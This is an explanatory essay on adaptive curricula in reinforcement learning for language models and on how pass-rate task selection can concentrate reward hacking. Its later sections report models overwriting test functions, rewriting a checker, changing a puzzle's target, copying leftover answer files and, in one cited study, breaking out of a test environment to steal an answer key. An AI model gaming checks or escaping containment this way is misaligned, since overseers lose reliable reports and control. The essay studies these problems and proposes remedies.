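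*Restoring the Sweet Spot* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) repeats the analysis for GRPO, which divides rewards by their standard deviation. The main term of the distance then no longer depends on the pass rate, but the factor √(p(1-p)) in the update still favours tasks of intermediate difficulty.

### What the derivation assumes

All of this assumes the reward is correct. If the checker makes mistakes, or a model can cheat it, p measures something different. *Rate or Fate?* finds that when false passes and false failures are not equally common, the point of fastest learning moves away from 50% but remains intermediate.

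The derivation also treats all tasks as equally worth learning. If a model guesses the answers to true-or-false questions, its pass rate is 50% and the learnability score is at its maximum, but the reasoning in its successful rollouts is no better than in its failed ones. The model can learn only which answer to give to each question. A proof technique that it finds once in 50 attempts might be far more useful, but the score for that task is only 0.02.

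Finally, the algebra considers one task and one small training step, and assumes that learning one task doesn't affect another. *The Implicit Curriculum* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analyses reasoning tasks made up of smaller steps and finds that easier problems become learnable first and influence which harder ones become learnable next. An easy task with a low score could therefore be worth keeping because it helps the model learn harder ones later. The formula also omits interference between tasks, such as the forgetting seen in game-playing agents. Experiments have to test whether the rule speeds up training despite these omissions, and the next section covers the measured gains.

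Even if every assumption held, the result would describe only how fast a model learns. Suppose a model solves each of two tasks half the time, succeeding on the first when it checks its arithmetic and on the second when it guesses a pattern from small cases. The factor p(1-p) is the same for both, but S - F points towards checking on the first task and guessing on the second. A curriculum that selects tasks only by pass rate can't distinguish them.

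Habits that are equally common in successes and failures cancel out of S - F, so the expected update doesn't change them. A single group can still shift them by chance. If the only successful rollout out of eight flatters the user, GRPO reinforces the flattery along with the solution. Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards makes the squared advantages in every mixed group add up to G. A group with one success therefore moves such habits at random about as far as an evenly split group does, but provides less signal about the task. These random shifts would partly cancel over thousands of steps, though the algebra alone doesn't show how much drift would remain.

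## How adaptive curricula are used to train language models

Trainers can find tasks that the model solves about half the time by measuring its pass rate on each task, but this takes several rollouts per task. Zhang and colleagues point out that generating rollouts already takes up most of the running time in this kind of training. The main designs differ in when they judge difficulty and how much computation they use to do so.

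### Dropping groups that give no signal

*DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, measures difficulty after the model has attempted the questions. In its "dynamic sampling" step, described earlier, the model writes 16 rollouts per question, and the trainer replaces all-right and all-wrong groups by drawing more questions until every question in the batch has mixed results. The DAPO team added this step because the share of questions with perfect scores kept rising during training, so fewer questions in each batch contributed to the update.

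Dynamic sampling is adaptive, but it changes the mix of tasks less than it seems to. The groups it discards would have added nothing to a GRPO update that has no penalty for moving away from the starting model, and DAPO has no such penalty. For a given state of the model, the average update therefore points in much the same direction with or without dynamic sampling, but it is larger and less noisy because every question in the batch contributes. Any side effect should then come mainly from faster learning, not from a different selection of tasks.

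*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticises DAPO's rule for concentrating training on a narrow band of medium-difficulty problems. Plain GRPO has the same bias, since the model learns nothing under GRPO from the groups that DAPO discards. Reinforce-Ada shifts training towards harder questions by giving them more rollouts.

Bae and colleagues' online difficulty filtering is stricter than DAPO's. It repeatedly samples and discards tasks until the model's rewards reach a target range, according to *Efficient Reinforcement Finetuning via Adaptive Curriculum Learning* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2025). A filter with a narrower band than DAPO's also removes tasks that would have contributed to the update, so it can change what the model learns as well as how fast it learns.

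### Moving a difficulty target

Shi and colleagues' method, AdaRFT, measures each problem's difficulty once, before training. A separate model attempts each problem 128 times, and the difficulty is the percentage of attempts that fail. During training, AdaRFT adjusts a target difficulty T, which starts at 0.

At each step, the trainer takes the 1,024 problems whose difficulty is closest to T, trains the model on them and calculates the average reward R. The new target is

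T + 50 × tanh(2 × (R - 0.5)),

kept within the range of difficulties in the data. Near zero, tanh is almost a straight line, and it levels off further out, so an unusual batch can move the target by at most 38 points. Three steps with invented rewards show how the target moves:

| Step | Target | Average reward | Change | New target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.75 | +23.1 | 23.1 |
| 2 | 23.1 | 0.60 | +9.9 | 33.0 |
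| 3 | 33.0 | 0.45 | -5.0 | 28.0 |

In the third step the model fails more than half the time, so the next batch is easier. Shi and colleagues compared target average rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and 0.5 gave the highest accuracy.

AdaRFT needs no extra rollouts during training. However, its difficulty scores are based on another model's failures, and the target difficulty is adjusted using only the batch's average reward. That average can hide a mix of trivial and impossible problems.

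### Predicting difficulty before the model tries

In *Prompt Curriculum Learning for Efficient LLM Post-Training*, Gao, Kim and colleagues (2025) train a second network alongside the main model to predict the main model's chance of solving each problem. They then choose problems with a predicted chance of about 50%, which they had found to be the most sample-efficient. On two sets of maths problems, the network identified suitable problems 12.1 and 16.9 times as fast as filtering by rollouts. Those figures cover only the search for problems, so training as a whole speeds up by much less.

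*Goldilocks RL* also uses a predictor, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters. For each place in the batch, the trainer draws eight candidate questions at random, and the predictor estimates how much the rewards will vary on each. The trainer usually takes the question with the highest estimate. One time in five, it takes a random candidate instead, so that the predictor also gets feedback on questions whose estimates are too low. The main model then writes 16 rollouts for each chosen question, and the trainer records how much the rewards actually varied. The trainer periodically retrains the predictor on the most recent results.

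Because the predictor works from the text of a question, it can assess questions that the main model has never attempted. This is useful for Mahrooghi and colleagues, whose larger pool contains over 3 million problems. Relying on the text could also lead the predictor to favour topics or formats that tend to have middling pass rates. A rule meant to select only by difficulty would then also change the subject matter of training.

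### Working from easy to hard

Some trainers decide in advance how quickly difficulty will rise, as Parashar and colleagues do in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025). Shi and colleagues tested a version in which difficulty rises linearly throughout the run. With their 1.5-billion-parameter model, the average reward began well above one half, then fell below it and kept falling, because difficulty rose faster than the model improved. *Learning Like Humans* (2025) proposes a compromise in which the trainer keeps an easy-to-hard order but re-ranks each batch shortly before using it.

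Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *AdaCuRL*, let the model's results decide when harder tasks enter. The model first attempts each problem 100 times. The trainer removes problems with a pass rate below 5% or above 95%, sorts the rest and divides them into equal buckets. Training starts on the easiest bucket with a competence score c of 0. After every 512 samples, the trainer adds

(r - 0.5) × max(1 - c, 0.5)

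to the score, where r is the average reward on the newest bucket. With three buckets, the second enters when c reaches 1/3. For example, if r stays at 0.7, c rises to 0.20 after the first update and 0.36 after the second, and the second bucket opens.

The earlier buckets stay in use, which is meant to prevent forgetting. When a 3-billion-parameter model was given problems it had seen before, its average reward had fallen on 1,048 of 5,528 revisits, or 19%. Some of those falls must be due to chance, since each group contains only a few rollouts. But removing the earlier buckets lowered final accuracy by 1.2 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model.

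AdaCuRL also changes the update rule. Ordinary GRPO can include a penalty for moving away from a reference model. When a group's answers are all right or all wrong, only this penalty affects the update, and it pulls the model back towards the reference. AdaCuRL leaves out the penalty for those groups and resets the reference to the current model whenever it adds a new bucket.

### Gains in speed and in accuracy

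The table compares each method with a baseline that lacks it. "Fewer steps" is the reduction in training steps needed to reach the same accuracy. For AdaRFT, this figure includes only the runs with an even mix of difficulties.

| Method | Model size | Training problems | Baseline | Fewer steps | Accuracy gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO's dynamic sampling | 32B | 17,000 | Same recipe without it | Faster, no figure | 8 |
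| AdaRFT | 1.5B | 10,000 | PPO | 36% | 3.9 |
| AdaRFT | 7B | 10,000 | PPO | 25% | 2.2 |
| Goldilocks RL | 1B to 7B | Over 3 million | GRPO | 28% to 64% | 2.7 to 4.3 |
| Goldilocks RL | 1B to 7B | About 50,000 | GRPO | 26% to 78% | 0.3 to 4.5 |
| AdaCuRL | 1.5B | 7,000 | GRPO | Not reported | 3.5 |
| AdaCuRL | 7B | 7,000 | GRPO | Not reported | 5.5 |

All the problems are mathematical. PPO, which predates GRPO, compares each rollout's reward with a learned prediction of that reward instead of a group average.

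Adaptive curricula speed up learning fairly consistently, but their accuracy gains are harder to interpret. A model that learns faster will score higher until the slower one catches up, even if both would eventually reach the same level. AdaRFT's runs lasted only about 100 steps, which may be too short to show whether the baseline would have caught up. *Prompt replay*, which reuses medium-difficulty problems, sped up learning at first, but with aggressive reuse, accuracy could level off earlier and end up no better than the baseline.

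Small test sets add to the uncertainty. DAPO's gain, from 42% to 50%, is on a contest with 30 problems, so it amounts to between two and three more problems solved. DAPO uses 32 attempts at the contest to reduce noise, but reports one score per recipe. It also adds dynamic sampling only after four other improvements, and the effect of dynamic sampling without them could be different.

AdaRFT's accuracy is an average over six tests, including a 40-problem contest. In the runs with an even mix of difficulties, that contest accounts for about two thirds of the smaller model's gain over PPO and 94% of the larger model's. On the four biggest tests, the average gain is about 0.8 points for the smaller model and 0.3 for the larger. AdaRFT also beat PPO when most of the training problems were easy or most were hard, and its gains were smallest with the mostly easy set.

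*Goldilocks RL* has the best evidence for a lasting gain in accuracy. Mahrooghi and colleagues trained for between 13,400 and 40,000 steps on the larger pool and tested on 5,000 held-out problems. They repeated the experiment with four random seeds for one 1.5-billion-parameter model. Its average accuracy was 44.5% with the selector and 40.3% without it, with standard deviations below 0.6 points. To account for the predictor's hardware, they ran it on one of the eight processors that plain GRPO used for training. But the held-out problems came from the same collection as the training problems, so the result is little evidence about other kinds of task.

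Prompt Curriculum Learning did much worse in the same experiments, ending below plain GRPO in seven of ten combinations of model and dataset. However, *HeaPA* (2026) reports that a similar method clearly beat GRPO on one maths dataset. In that version, the model being trained estimated the difficulty itself, so better predictions might explain the difference, but the two papers also used different data and training settings.

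Static curricula have had mixed results. Shi and colleagues filtered the data once, before training, to remove problems that the model solved at most 10% or at least 90% of the time. This made almost no difference to either model's final accuracy in the runs with an even mix of difficulties. A fixed easy-to-hard order did slightly better in the AdaCuRL experiments, beating GRPO on shuffled data by 1.4 points with the 1.5-billion-parameter maths model and 1.8 points with the 7-billion-parameter one.

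The benefit may disappear outside mathematics. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) found no consistent advantage over uniform sampling on deductive reasoning tasks, either with GRPO or with supervised training on worked examples. In *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics* (2026), an easy-to-hard curriculum scored 20.5% on Sudoku and random order scored 16.4%. On code, random order scored higher, with 60.7% compared with 58.0% for the curriculum.

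### When harder tasks stop helping

*A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* tests whether staying at medium difficulty produces the best model. Li and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with eight rollouts per problem. One curriculum used only problems the model currently solved in three to five rollouts. A staged curriculum started with problems it solved in five to seven rollouts, then moved to progressively harder ones.

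The researchers set aside 128 problems for each band and tested the model on them every 50 updates to decide when to move on. If two consecutive tests showed no clear improvement on the best score so far, they started the next band from the best saved version of the model.

The starting model solved 61.4% of the test problems. The results are averages over three random seeds:

| Training | Test accuracy |
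|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 64.4% |
| Medium band only (3 to 5 correct) | 64.5% |
| Fixed easy-to-hard order | 65.2% |
| Staged, up to the moderately hard band (2 to 4 correct) | 65.9% |
| Staged, after 100 more updates in the hardest band (1 to 3 correct) | 64.1% |

Training only on medium-difficulty problems ended up no better than standard GRPO, even though those problems should give the strongest signal. Moving on to moderately hard problems helped. In the run the paper describes in most detail, test accuracy rose from 63.3% to 64.0% during training on medium problems and to 65.6% during training on moderately hard ones, then fell to 63.5% during training on the hardest.

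The paper doesn't test what caused the fall, but weak updates are an unlikely explanation. With groups of eight, GRPO's expected update at a 25% pass rate is about 82% as large as at 50%, if successes and failures differ by as much at both rates. A slightly smaller update should slow the improvement, not reverse it. The model may have forgotten how to solve easier problems, but that can't fully explain the fall, because accuracy also dropped by five to seven points on the problems set aside for the hardest band.

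On hard problems, the model may also be more likely to reach the right answer by luck, through faulty reasoning. GRPO gives a lone success the largest weight, so it would strongly reinforce such reasoning. Nobody has checked whether this happened here.

The decline may also have begun earlier than the averages suggest. In two of the three runs, accuracy on test problems from the moderately hard band fell by 9 and 12 points in the 100 updates after it peaked. The researchers discarded those updates by going back to the best saved version, so part of the staged curriculum's advantage may come from that step as well as from the choice of difficulty.

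The differences are also small. The staged curriculum beat the medium band by 1.4 points, or about 19 of the 1,319 test problems, although it did so with all three seeds. It beat the fixed order by 0.7 points, and most of that gap comes from one seed. The fixed order did well even though its difficulty estimates had gone out of date. Late in training, one block of problems with an expected pass rate of 40% had an actual pass rate of 56%.

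The researchers reported the other methods' best test scores from anywhere in the run, which probably understates the staged curriculum's advantage. But the staged curriculum also had fewer training problems and its own rule for saving models, so difficulty was not the only difference. The experiment also doesn't measure compute savings, since the model still had to attempt problems before the trainer could exclude them.

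### What laboratories disclose

Companies publish little about how they select tasks for their leading models. The DAPO team released its code and data partly because OpenAI's and DeepSeek's accounts of their reasoning models had left out details needed to reproduce the results. The team's first attempt with plain GRPO scored 30% on a contest where DeepSeek had reported 47% with the same base model.

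Most of the available descriptions are of static selection, where problems are chosen before training. Shi and colleagues report that the developers of Kimi k1.5 (a model from the Chinese company Moonshot), Open-Reasoner-Zero and ZR1-1.5B measured pass rates on the whole dataset before training and removed problems that were too easy or too hard. Li, Huang and colleagues at Alibaba describe Kimi k1.5's curriculum as designed by hand and not adjusted in response to the model's results.

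Companies have also used adaptive selection in published research. DAPO came partly from ByteDance and AdaCuRL from Alibaba, and two of the three researchers behind *Goldilocks RL* were affiliated with Apple. These publications show that companies have the methods, but not whether they use them for their main products. The models in these papers are also much smaller and older than the strongest models of late 2026.

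### Behaviour other than accuracy

Most of these experiments measured little besides accuracy, reward and response length. None of the five main ones (DAPO, AdaRFT, *Goldilocks RL*, AdaCuRL and *A Step Harder*) measured how often models cheated or deferred to a user's mistaken suggestion. Li, Huang and colleagues did try to stop the model from exploiting superficial patterns in the answers, by rewriting multiple-choice questions so that the expected answer included both the option's letter and its content.

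*DAPO* reports that its model almost never checked or reconsidered its work early in training, but later did both. In one geometry problem, for instance, the model stopped partway through to rethink the angle between two planes. The paper gives examples instead of counts and doesn't compare these habits with and without dynamic sampling, so the change can't be attributed to the curriculum. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* did compare curricula on one such measure, response length, and found very similar distributions across them.

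AdaCuRL comes closest to testing a wider trait. It evaluates models that process images on HallusionBench, which tests whether a model is misled by visual illusions or by its own assumptions about an image. A 3-billion-parameter model scored 45.7% before training. Separate versions of it scored 50.6% after training on 10,000 easy problems, 46.8% after training on 10,000 hard ones, and 49.0% after training with the full curriculum.

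This suggests that the difficulty of the maths problems used in training can affect how reliably a model describes what it sees. But the easy and hard sets contained different problems, and the paper reports only one score for each version. The model trained on easy problems also did better on average across five general tests, so the gap may reflect broader skill more than a tendency to invent details.

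DAPO also reports that the final reward on training problems often had little correlation with accuracy on held-out problems, and attributes this to overfitting. This is a problem for any curriculum guided by reward. AdaRFT and AdaCuRL, for example, both introduce harder tasks when the training reward rises. They could therefore give a model harder tasks because it has become better at earning reward on the current problems, without a matching improvement in the skill those problems were meant to teach.

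## What a pass-rate selector does when some passes are cheats

Suppose a model solves a task correctly with probability c and produces a rewarded hack with probability h. Its pass rate is p = c + h. A selector that works from rewards can measure only this sum, but how much training reinforces correct solutions or hacks depends on both c and h.

In large groups, GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives every success an advantage of √((1-p)/p), whether it is honest or not. Multiplying the advantage by how often each behaviour occurs gives the average push on it:

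- hacking: h × √((1-p)/p)
- correct solving: c × √((1-p)/p)

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable checkers, makes the more general point that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including false positives.

On any single task, hacking therefore receives a share h/p of the reinforcement given to successes. A selector can't change that share directly, only how much each task counts. It concentrates hacking if the tasks it favours have a higher h/p than the tasks it leaves out.

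### A worked example

The rates in this example are invented, and the results are inferred from the formula, not measured. A pool contains four equally common types of task, all with the same loophole. Early in training, the model uses the loophole in 2% of its attempts at each type.

| Early in training | Correct (c) | Hack (h) | Pass rate | Push on correct solving | Push on hacking | In 20% to 80% band |
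|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 96% | 2% | 98% | 0.137 | 0.003 | No |
| Medium | 48% | 2% | 50% | 0.480 | 0.020 | Yes |
| Hard | 8% | 2% | 10% | 0.240 | 0.060 | No |
| Unsolved | 0% | 2% | 2% | 0 | 0.140 | No |

Under uniform sampling, hacking gets about 21% of the total push. Most of this comes from the unsolved tasks, where every success is a hack and gets an advantage of 7 because it is rare. A curriculum that keeps only tasks with pass rates between 20% and 80% trains on the medium tasks alone, which reduces hacking's share to 4%.

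Later, the model has become better at honest work, but it has also learned to use the loophole, mainly on tasks it rarely solves.

| Later in training | Correct (c) | Hack (h) | Pass rate | Push on correct solving | Push on hacking | In 20% to 80% band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 98% | 1% | 99% | 0.098 | 0.001 | No |
| Medium | 90% | 8% | 98% | 0.129 | 0.011 | No |
| Hard | 30% | 20% | 50% | 0.300 | 0.200 | Yes |
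| Unsolved | 0% | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0.458 | Yes |

The medium tasks have now left the band and the two hardest types have entered it. Hacking accounts for 56% of the total push under uniform sampling and 69% under the band. Because the band fills the whole batch with the tasks it admits, it also almost doubles the average push on hacking per task in the batch, from 0.17 to 0.33, while the push on correct solving rises only from 0.13 to 0.15. The same rule therefore protects the model from hacking at first and concentrates hacking later.

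Smaller groups weaken both effects, since a lone success in a group of eight can't have an advantage above 2.65. With groups of eight, Bay and Yearick's exact formula gives hacking a share of 14% without the band and 4% with it early on. Later, the shares are 63% without the band and 68% with it. DAPO's dynamic sampling, which drops only groups without a signal, should leave the shares as they are under uniform sampling. The concentration comes from excluding tasks that would have supplied some honest successes.

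If the model comes to hack the unsolved tasks in 95% of attempts, their pass rate rises above the band. They then look mastered, though the model has never solved one. The selector stops choosing them, so training no longer reinforces the hack on those tasks, but the model also loses any chance to learn the honest solution. A curriculum like AdaRFT, which raises its target difficulty when the average reward is high, would respond to the hacked rewards by supplying harder tasks.

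Whether hacking displaces honest work on a task depends on which is already more common. In a simple model, each behaviour has one adjustable score, and a higher score makes the behaviour more likely. When both behaviours pass, each update raises the score of the more common one by more. Correct solving would therefore pull further ahead on the hard tasks, where it leads hacking 30% to 20%. On the unsolved tasks, hacking is the only behaviour that passes. Real tasks share parameters, however, so a hack that grows on the unsolved tasks can spread to the hard ones and overtake correct solving there.

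### Do harder tasks attract more hacking?

The second half of the example assumes that hacking grows most where honest solutions are rare. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, found some support for this when they trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on medium and hard LeetCode programming problems. Each model could earn the reward by solving the problem or by writing its own version of the function that ran the tests. The prompt contained no instruction to write that function.

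Hacking came in three phases, in all five runs of each model:

- For roughly the first 10 steps, many rollouts replaced the tests, but the replacements contained checks that the model's own code failed. Attempts at hacking were common, but h was low because few of them earned the reward.
- Until about step 25, the models mostly tried to solve the exercises honestly, with little success.
- The models then went back to replacing the tests, this time with statements that printed a message and checked nothing. These replacements worked whatever the exercise was, and hacking took over.

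After training, Phi-4-mini hacked 99.9% of test exercises when it could replace the tests. When it couldn't, it solved 1.2%, compared with 15.2% for a copy trained without the loophole.

Wu and Tang suspected that the models returned to hacking because they earned too little reward from honest solutions. They first made the training exercises easier. Phi-4-mini then kept solving them honestly and never returned to hacking, but Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer, still did. They also capped the number of correct rollouts that could contribute to each update, at values from 50 down to 10 of the 256 rollouts in a step. Lower caps made both models return to hacking sooner. The cap is the more informative test because it weakens the reinforcement of correct solutions without making the tasks harder. The result suggests that difficulty matters largely because it makes honest successes scarce.

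Tests of finished models give similar evidence. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models multi-step tasks in standard and hard versions. The hard versions had more data, tighter limits and stricter requirements, but the same shortcuts. A typical honest solution took 12 tool calls on the standard versions and 23 on the hard ones. All 13 models took shortcuts more often on the hard versions. The rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for OpenAI's o3 and from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude's increase alone could be chance, but chance is unlikely to explain an increase in all 13 models.

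Those models are now old, but newer ones show a similar pattern. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, tested five agents, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 89 command-line tasks. They planted a folder containing the reference solution and the tests, with a note that nobody should explore it. Even when warned in general terms against unintended solutions, the agents tended to open the planted files more often on harder tasks.

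### When hacking falls with difficulty

*Countdown-Code* found less hacking on harder problems. After training models on its arithmetic puzzle, Khalifa and colleagues tested them on two sets of programming exercises, HumanEval and the harder LeetCode. For solutions that passed the visible tests, the table gives the percentage that a monitoring model judged to be hacks.

| Model | HumanEval | LeetCode |
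|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 38% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 41% | 10% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17% | 10% |

This measure is close to h/p, the share of the push that goes to hacking, but not identical to it, because some honest programs contain bugs that the visible tests miss. If the same rates held during training, moving to the harder exercises would reduce that share.

Khalifa and colleagues suggest that the harder exercises also made successful hacking harder. They didn't test this directly, and the two sets of exercises differ in other ways, but this explanation would reconcile the findings. "Difficulty" can refer to the honest solution or to the hack. Thaman made the honest work harder without changing the shortcuts, whereas the move from HumanEval to LeetCode may have made both harder.

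Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, varied the two kinds of difficulty separately. They had five models play simple games with access to a file system containing planted shortcuts. Hacking generally became more common when they made honest play harder by allowing fewer guesses in a word game, adding disks to the Tower of Hanoi and shuffling a sliding puzzle more thoroughly. In another experiment with the word game, they hid the answer file deeper among other folders and, at the last level, encrypted it, which made hacking less common. Two of the models read the file every time when the prompt gave its location and never when they had to find it.

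The effect of a difficulty band therefore depends on whether the same hack works on every task. Wu and Tang's models found a hack that worked on every exercise, so h could be high even where c was zero, as in the second half of the example. Hacks that the model must devise separately for each task may become rarer as tasks get harder. A hard task with c = 0.02 and h = 0.01, for instance, has a 3% pass rate and falls outside the band.

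*Countdown-Code* also contains evidence that failure leads to hacking. In one puzzle, models had to combine 6, 83, 96 and 10 by arithmetic, using each number once, to reach 57. Two of the trained models tried a few combinations without success. One then rewrote the checker to accept any answer, and the other changed the target to 175, which it had managed to reach. The puzzle has a solution, 83 - 96/6 - 10, so c can be close to zero even when a task is solvable.

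h also depends on the model and its training before reinforcement learning. Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models with reinforcement learning alone, and only two learned to hack. They then took models that had not learned to hack and, before reinforcement learning, trained them to imitate about 15,600 worked examples from OpenAI's o4-mini, of which about 1.2% were hacks. After reinforcement learning, one of these models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, cheated on 96% of test puzzles. When they removed the hacks from the examples, its hacking rate stayed near zero. Llama-3.1-8B barely hacked even after training on the contaminated examples. A selector can amplify only the hacks that a model already produces, so the same curriculum may harm one model but not another.

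### Lenient tests and reliable loopholes

A program can pass undeservedly without being a hack. Khalifa and colleagues give the example of a program that sorts a list and adjusts its values correctly but mishandles the first value. It passed the three visible tests because none exposed the bug.

Such mistakes are less likely than hacks to take over. In the simplified model in *Rate or Fate?*, wrong answers die out if they pass the checker less often than right answers, and take over if they pass more often. For example, if right answers pass 95% of the time and wrong ones 20%, training still favours the right ones. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tested this prediction on weak but otherwise ordinary test suites and found that false passes did not increase during training.

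A reliable loophole is different, because a program that uses it can pass every time. The 20% in the example is an average over all wrong answers, so it could mean that every wrong answer has a one-in-five chance of passing, or that a fifth of them use a hack that always works. In the second case, training would reinforce the hack as strongly as a correct solution.

Averaging over tasks can also mislead. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* found that repairing the 18 worst of 250 test suites would remove about half of the false passes. A curriculum could therefore reward far more or far fewer false passes than the pool average suggests, depending on how often it selected those 18 tasks.

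### Loopholes in production training

Large AI companies also have trouble keeping loopholes out of their training tasks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) says that by that spring the company was producing training environments (tasks or families of tasks, with their tools and checkers) faster than it could vet them. Reward hacks and configuration errors were appearing faster than staff could filter or fix them.

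In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after seeing signs of reward hacking. The model had begun to write notes to a "reviewer" even on tasks that mentioned none, and had learned to collect a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only after repairs. The problems included broken tasks and configuration errors as well as hacks, so the share with exploitable loopholes was presumably lower. Some flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have because human reviewers wrongly dismissed the automated warnings.

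Anthropic reports that environments open to cheating, or impossible to solve without it, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour. The impossible tasks correspond to the unsolved tasks in the example, where c = 0 and training reinforces only hacking. If the model cheats successfully on 30% of its attempts at such a task, a pass-rate selector treats the task as well matched to the model's ability.

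*Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes a companion experiment in which researchers trained a large Claude model on 80 production environments known to be hackable. In simulated security tests, the resulting model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems to steal an answer key. It never carried out such attacks before this training. This is an extreme case of concentration, since the researchers chose the environments for their loopholes. It suggests what could happen if a selector favoured such tasks by accident, but it doesn't show that any selector has done so. Anthropic's account doesn't describe how the company selects tasks by difficulty, so the role of pass rates in its problems is unknown.

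The problem may grow, since Anthropic repeated in a later assessment of its security incidents that hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance. Its pre-release checks now include a test that has no permitted solution and so directly measures what a model does when c is zero.

### Correcting the pass rate

The most direct remedy is to select tasks by an estimate of c instead of p. For programming tasks, a trainer can hide some tests and count a rollout as a pass only if it also passes them. Programs that hard-code the visible answers would then usually count as failures. The hidden tests must run where the model's code can't alter them, or code that replaces the test function will pass them too.

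In the second half of the example, a band based on c would admit only the hard tasks. Hacking's share of the push would fall from 69% to 40%, compared with 56% under uniform sampling. The hard tasks would still reward hacks, so correcting the selector without correcting the reward would solve only part of the problem.

Hidden tests also miss hacks that produce correct answers. In one of Thaman's tasks, the agent had to find certain records in a large log. In one run, o3 found a file left over from the grading system that contained the answers, and copied them. The output was correct, so no test of it would have caught the shortcut, which was visible only in the record of which files the agent had opened.

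The best protection in such cases is to remove the loophole. Thaman restricted access to files, protected the grading code and added stricter checks of intermediate steps. Together, these changes cut the rate of shortcuts from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks the models completed successfully hardly changed (from 83.2% to 82.8%). Removing the loophole lowers h itself, so it improves both the reward and the selector's estimate.

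Trainers can also remove or repair broken tasks. If the model earns rewards on a task but never passes its hidden tests, the task is worth inspecting. It may be impossible, or it may be a good task that the model can't yet solve. A reference solution that passes all the tests would show that the task can be solved. Since false passes can be concentrated in a few tasks, inspecting the most suspicious tasks first could eliminate many false passes with modest effort.

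Khalifa and colleagues reduced the reward for detected hacks from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. As the penalty increased, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's hacking rate fell from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on LeetCode. But the formula for GRPO implies that a partial penalty would not change the update on tasks the model never solves. When a group contains only hacks and failures, rewards of 0.25 and 0 produce the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the reduction. The penalty could still help the selector exclude these tasks if its band applied to the average reward. In the later half of the example, hacks worth 0.25 would lower that average on the unsolved tasks from 0.30 to 0.075, which would put them outside the band.

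Finally, trainers can exclude rollouts that a monitor flags as hacks from both the update and the pass-rate estimate, although hacks the monitor misses will still distort both. Even with cleaner estimates, trainers have to choose the order of tasks. Deng and colleagues found that hacking began sooner with an easy-first order than with many alternatives, possibly because the tasks with the fewest honest successes came late in training.

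## Experiments on task order and the start of reward hacking

Deng and colleagues came across the effect of an easy-first order while working on the broader problem of predicting, before a training run starts, when hacking will take over. They recorded 325 runs covering 33 recipes. A recipe specifies the model, the tasks and their order, and settings such as the learning rate and the number of rollouts per task. For each run, they noted the hacking onset, the first step at which at least half of the rollouts were hacks. The runs produced more than 19.3 million rollouts and took about 9,000 processor-hours.

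### Two loopholes in one set of problems

The models were versions of Qwen3 with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, and the tasks were medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode. The reward for a rollout was

0.5 × (the code compiles) + 3 × (the code passes the full tests or the loophole check),

where each bracket is 1 if true and 0 if false. A successful hack therefore earned 3.5, the same as a correct solution.

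In 305 of the runs, the loophole was a missing function. The prompts for 992 problems included the name of the function that would evaluate the solution, run_tests(), but not its code. A model could write its own version, and the loophole check then ran whatever it wrote. In the other 20 runs, the loophole check ran only the examples printed in the prompt, so a program could pass by hard-coding their answers, as the grid-painting program described earlier did.

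The researchers labelled every rollout as correct, a hack or neither. With the missing function, failed attempts to hack also counted as hacks, so the hacking rate could exceed the share of rollouts that earned the reward by hacking. The rule for the printed examples was stricter, and a program counted as a hack only if it passed every example and failed all the hidden tests. This was because a program that passed some hidden tests might be an honest solution with a bug.

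### A simulator of training

Instead of the model's parameters, the SimHack simulator tracks three probabilities for each problem: that the model solves it, hacks it or does neither. A simulated run has six steps:

1. Estimate the starting probabilities from real rollouts by the model before training (1,024 per problem for the missing-function loophole).
2. Take the next batch of problems in the order that the recipe sets.
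3. Draw simulated rollouts at random from those problems' current probabilities.
4. Give each rollout an advantage, as GRPO would.
5. Use the advantages to update the probabilities for every problem, including those outside the batch.
6. Return to step 2 with the new probabilities.

For the update in step 5, the simulator stores two numbers per problem, one for correct solving and one for hacking. Each records how far training has shifted the log odds of that behaviour relative to "neither". Leaving aside some smoothing, the rule is

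new shift = old shift + r × (a × old shift + b),

where r follows the learning rate, and a and b depend on the rollouts in the batch. The a term strengthens or weakens a tendency that training has already created, while the b term creates new ones. All shifts start at zero, so only b can set hacking off.

Suppose the model solves a problem 30% of the time, hacks it 2% of the time and otherwise fails. If the shift for hacking rises to 2, the hacking rate becomes 13%. If it rises to 4, the hacking rate becomes 53%, and correct solving falls to 14% even though the shift for solving hasn't changed. Hacking can therefore displace honest work even when nothing in training directly discourages honest work.

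The simulator calculates a and b using one set of numbers for how strongly each problem's rollouts influence other problems and another for how strongly each problem responds. Deng and colleagues fitted these numbers to ten runs of the smaller model, all with the same random order. They then simulated eight other recipes with the larger model, 100 times each, to predict the onset.

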